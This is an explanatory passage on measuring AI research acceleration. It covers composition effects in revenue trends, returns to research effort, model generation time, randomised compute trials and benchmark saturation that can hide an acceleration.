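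A combined trend can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd shows this for revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold all along. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it, and it would stop speeding up once Anthropic made up most of it. Likewise, if a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, the record for the best AI model starts to rise faster although neither company has changed its pace.

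A slowdown in AI progress could mean either that AI's help to researchers has stopped growing or that current methods have little left to discover. If AI made researchers ten times faster and then stopped getting more helpful, the extra speed would gradually fade because ideas would keep getting harder to find. So if progress stays at double its old pace for several years without faster growth in compute or staff, AI's contribution must still be increasing.

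Other measurements would separate these cases better:

| Measurement | One-time speedup | Continued acceleration | Approaching limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's speedup of research labour | rises, then stays put | rises with each new model | may keep rising |
| Generation time | shortens once | keeps shortening | stops shortening, and may lengthen |
| Software gain from each doubling of research effort | close to its past value | close to its past value or higher | falls well below its past value |

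The last row, the returns to research r, is the best sign of a limit because it shows whether extra research still produces progress. To estimate it, a company could train models of the same size with this year's methods and last year's, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same score. It could then divide the efficiency gain by the growth in research effort, counting labour and experiments separately. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

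Labour and experiments tend to grow together, so records alone may never show which of them caused the gains. A company could find out by giving randomly chosen research teams twice as much compute as the others for a few months. Randomly varying teams' access to AI assistance has become difficult. Kwa reports that METR had to give up a randomised trial because developers were so unwilling to work without AI.

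Generation time, measured from the start of work on one model until its successor takes over research tasks, is simpler to record. The time between public releases is not a good substitute, because companies use their models internally first. If generation time kept falling while each generation brought as much progress as before, AI development would be accelerating even if benchmarks no longer showed it.

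These measurements may soon become unreliable. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When models approach the top score on a test, their scores level off even if their abilities are improving faster than before, so an acceleration can look like a plateau.
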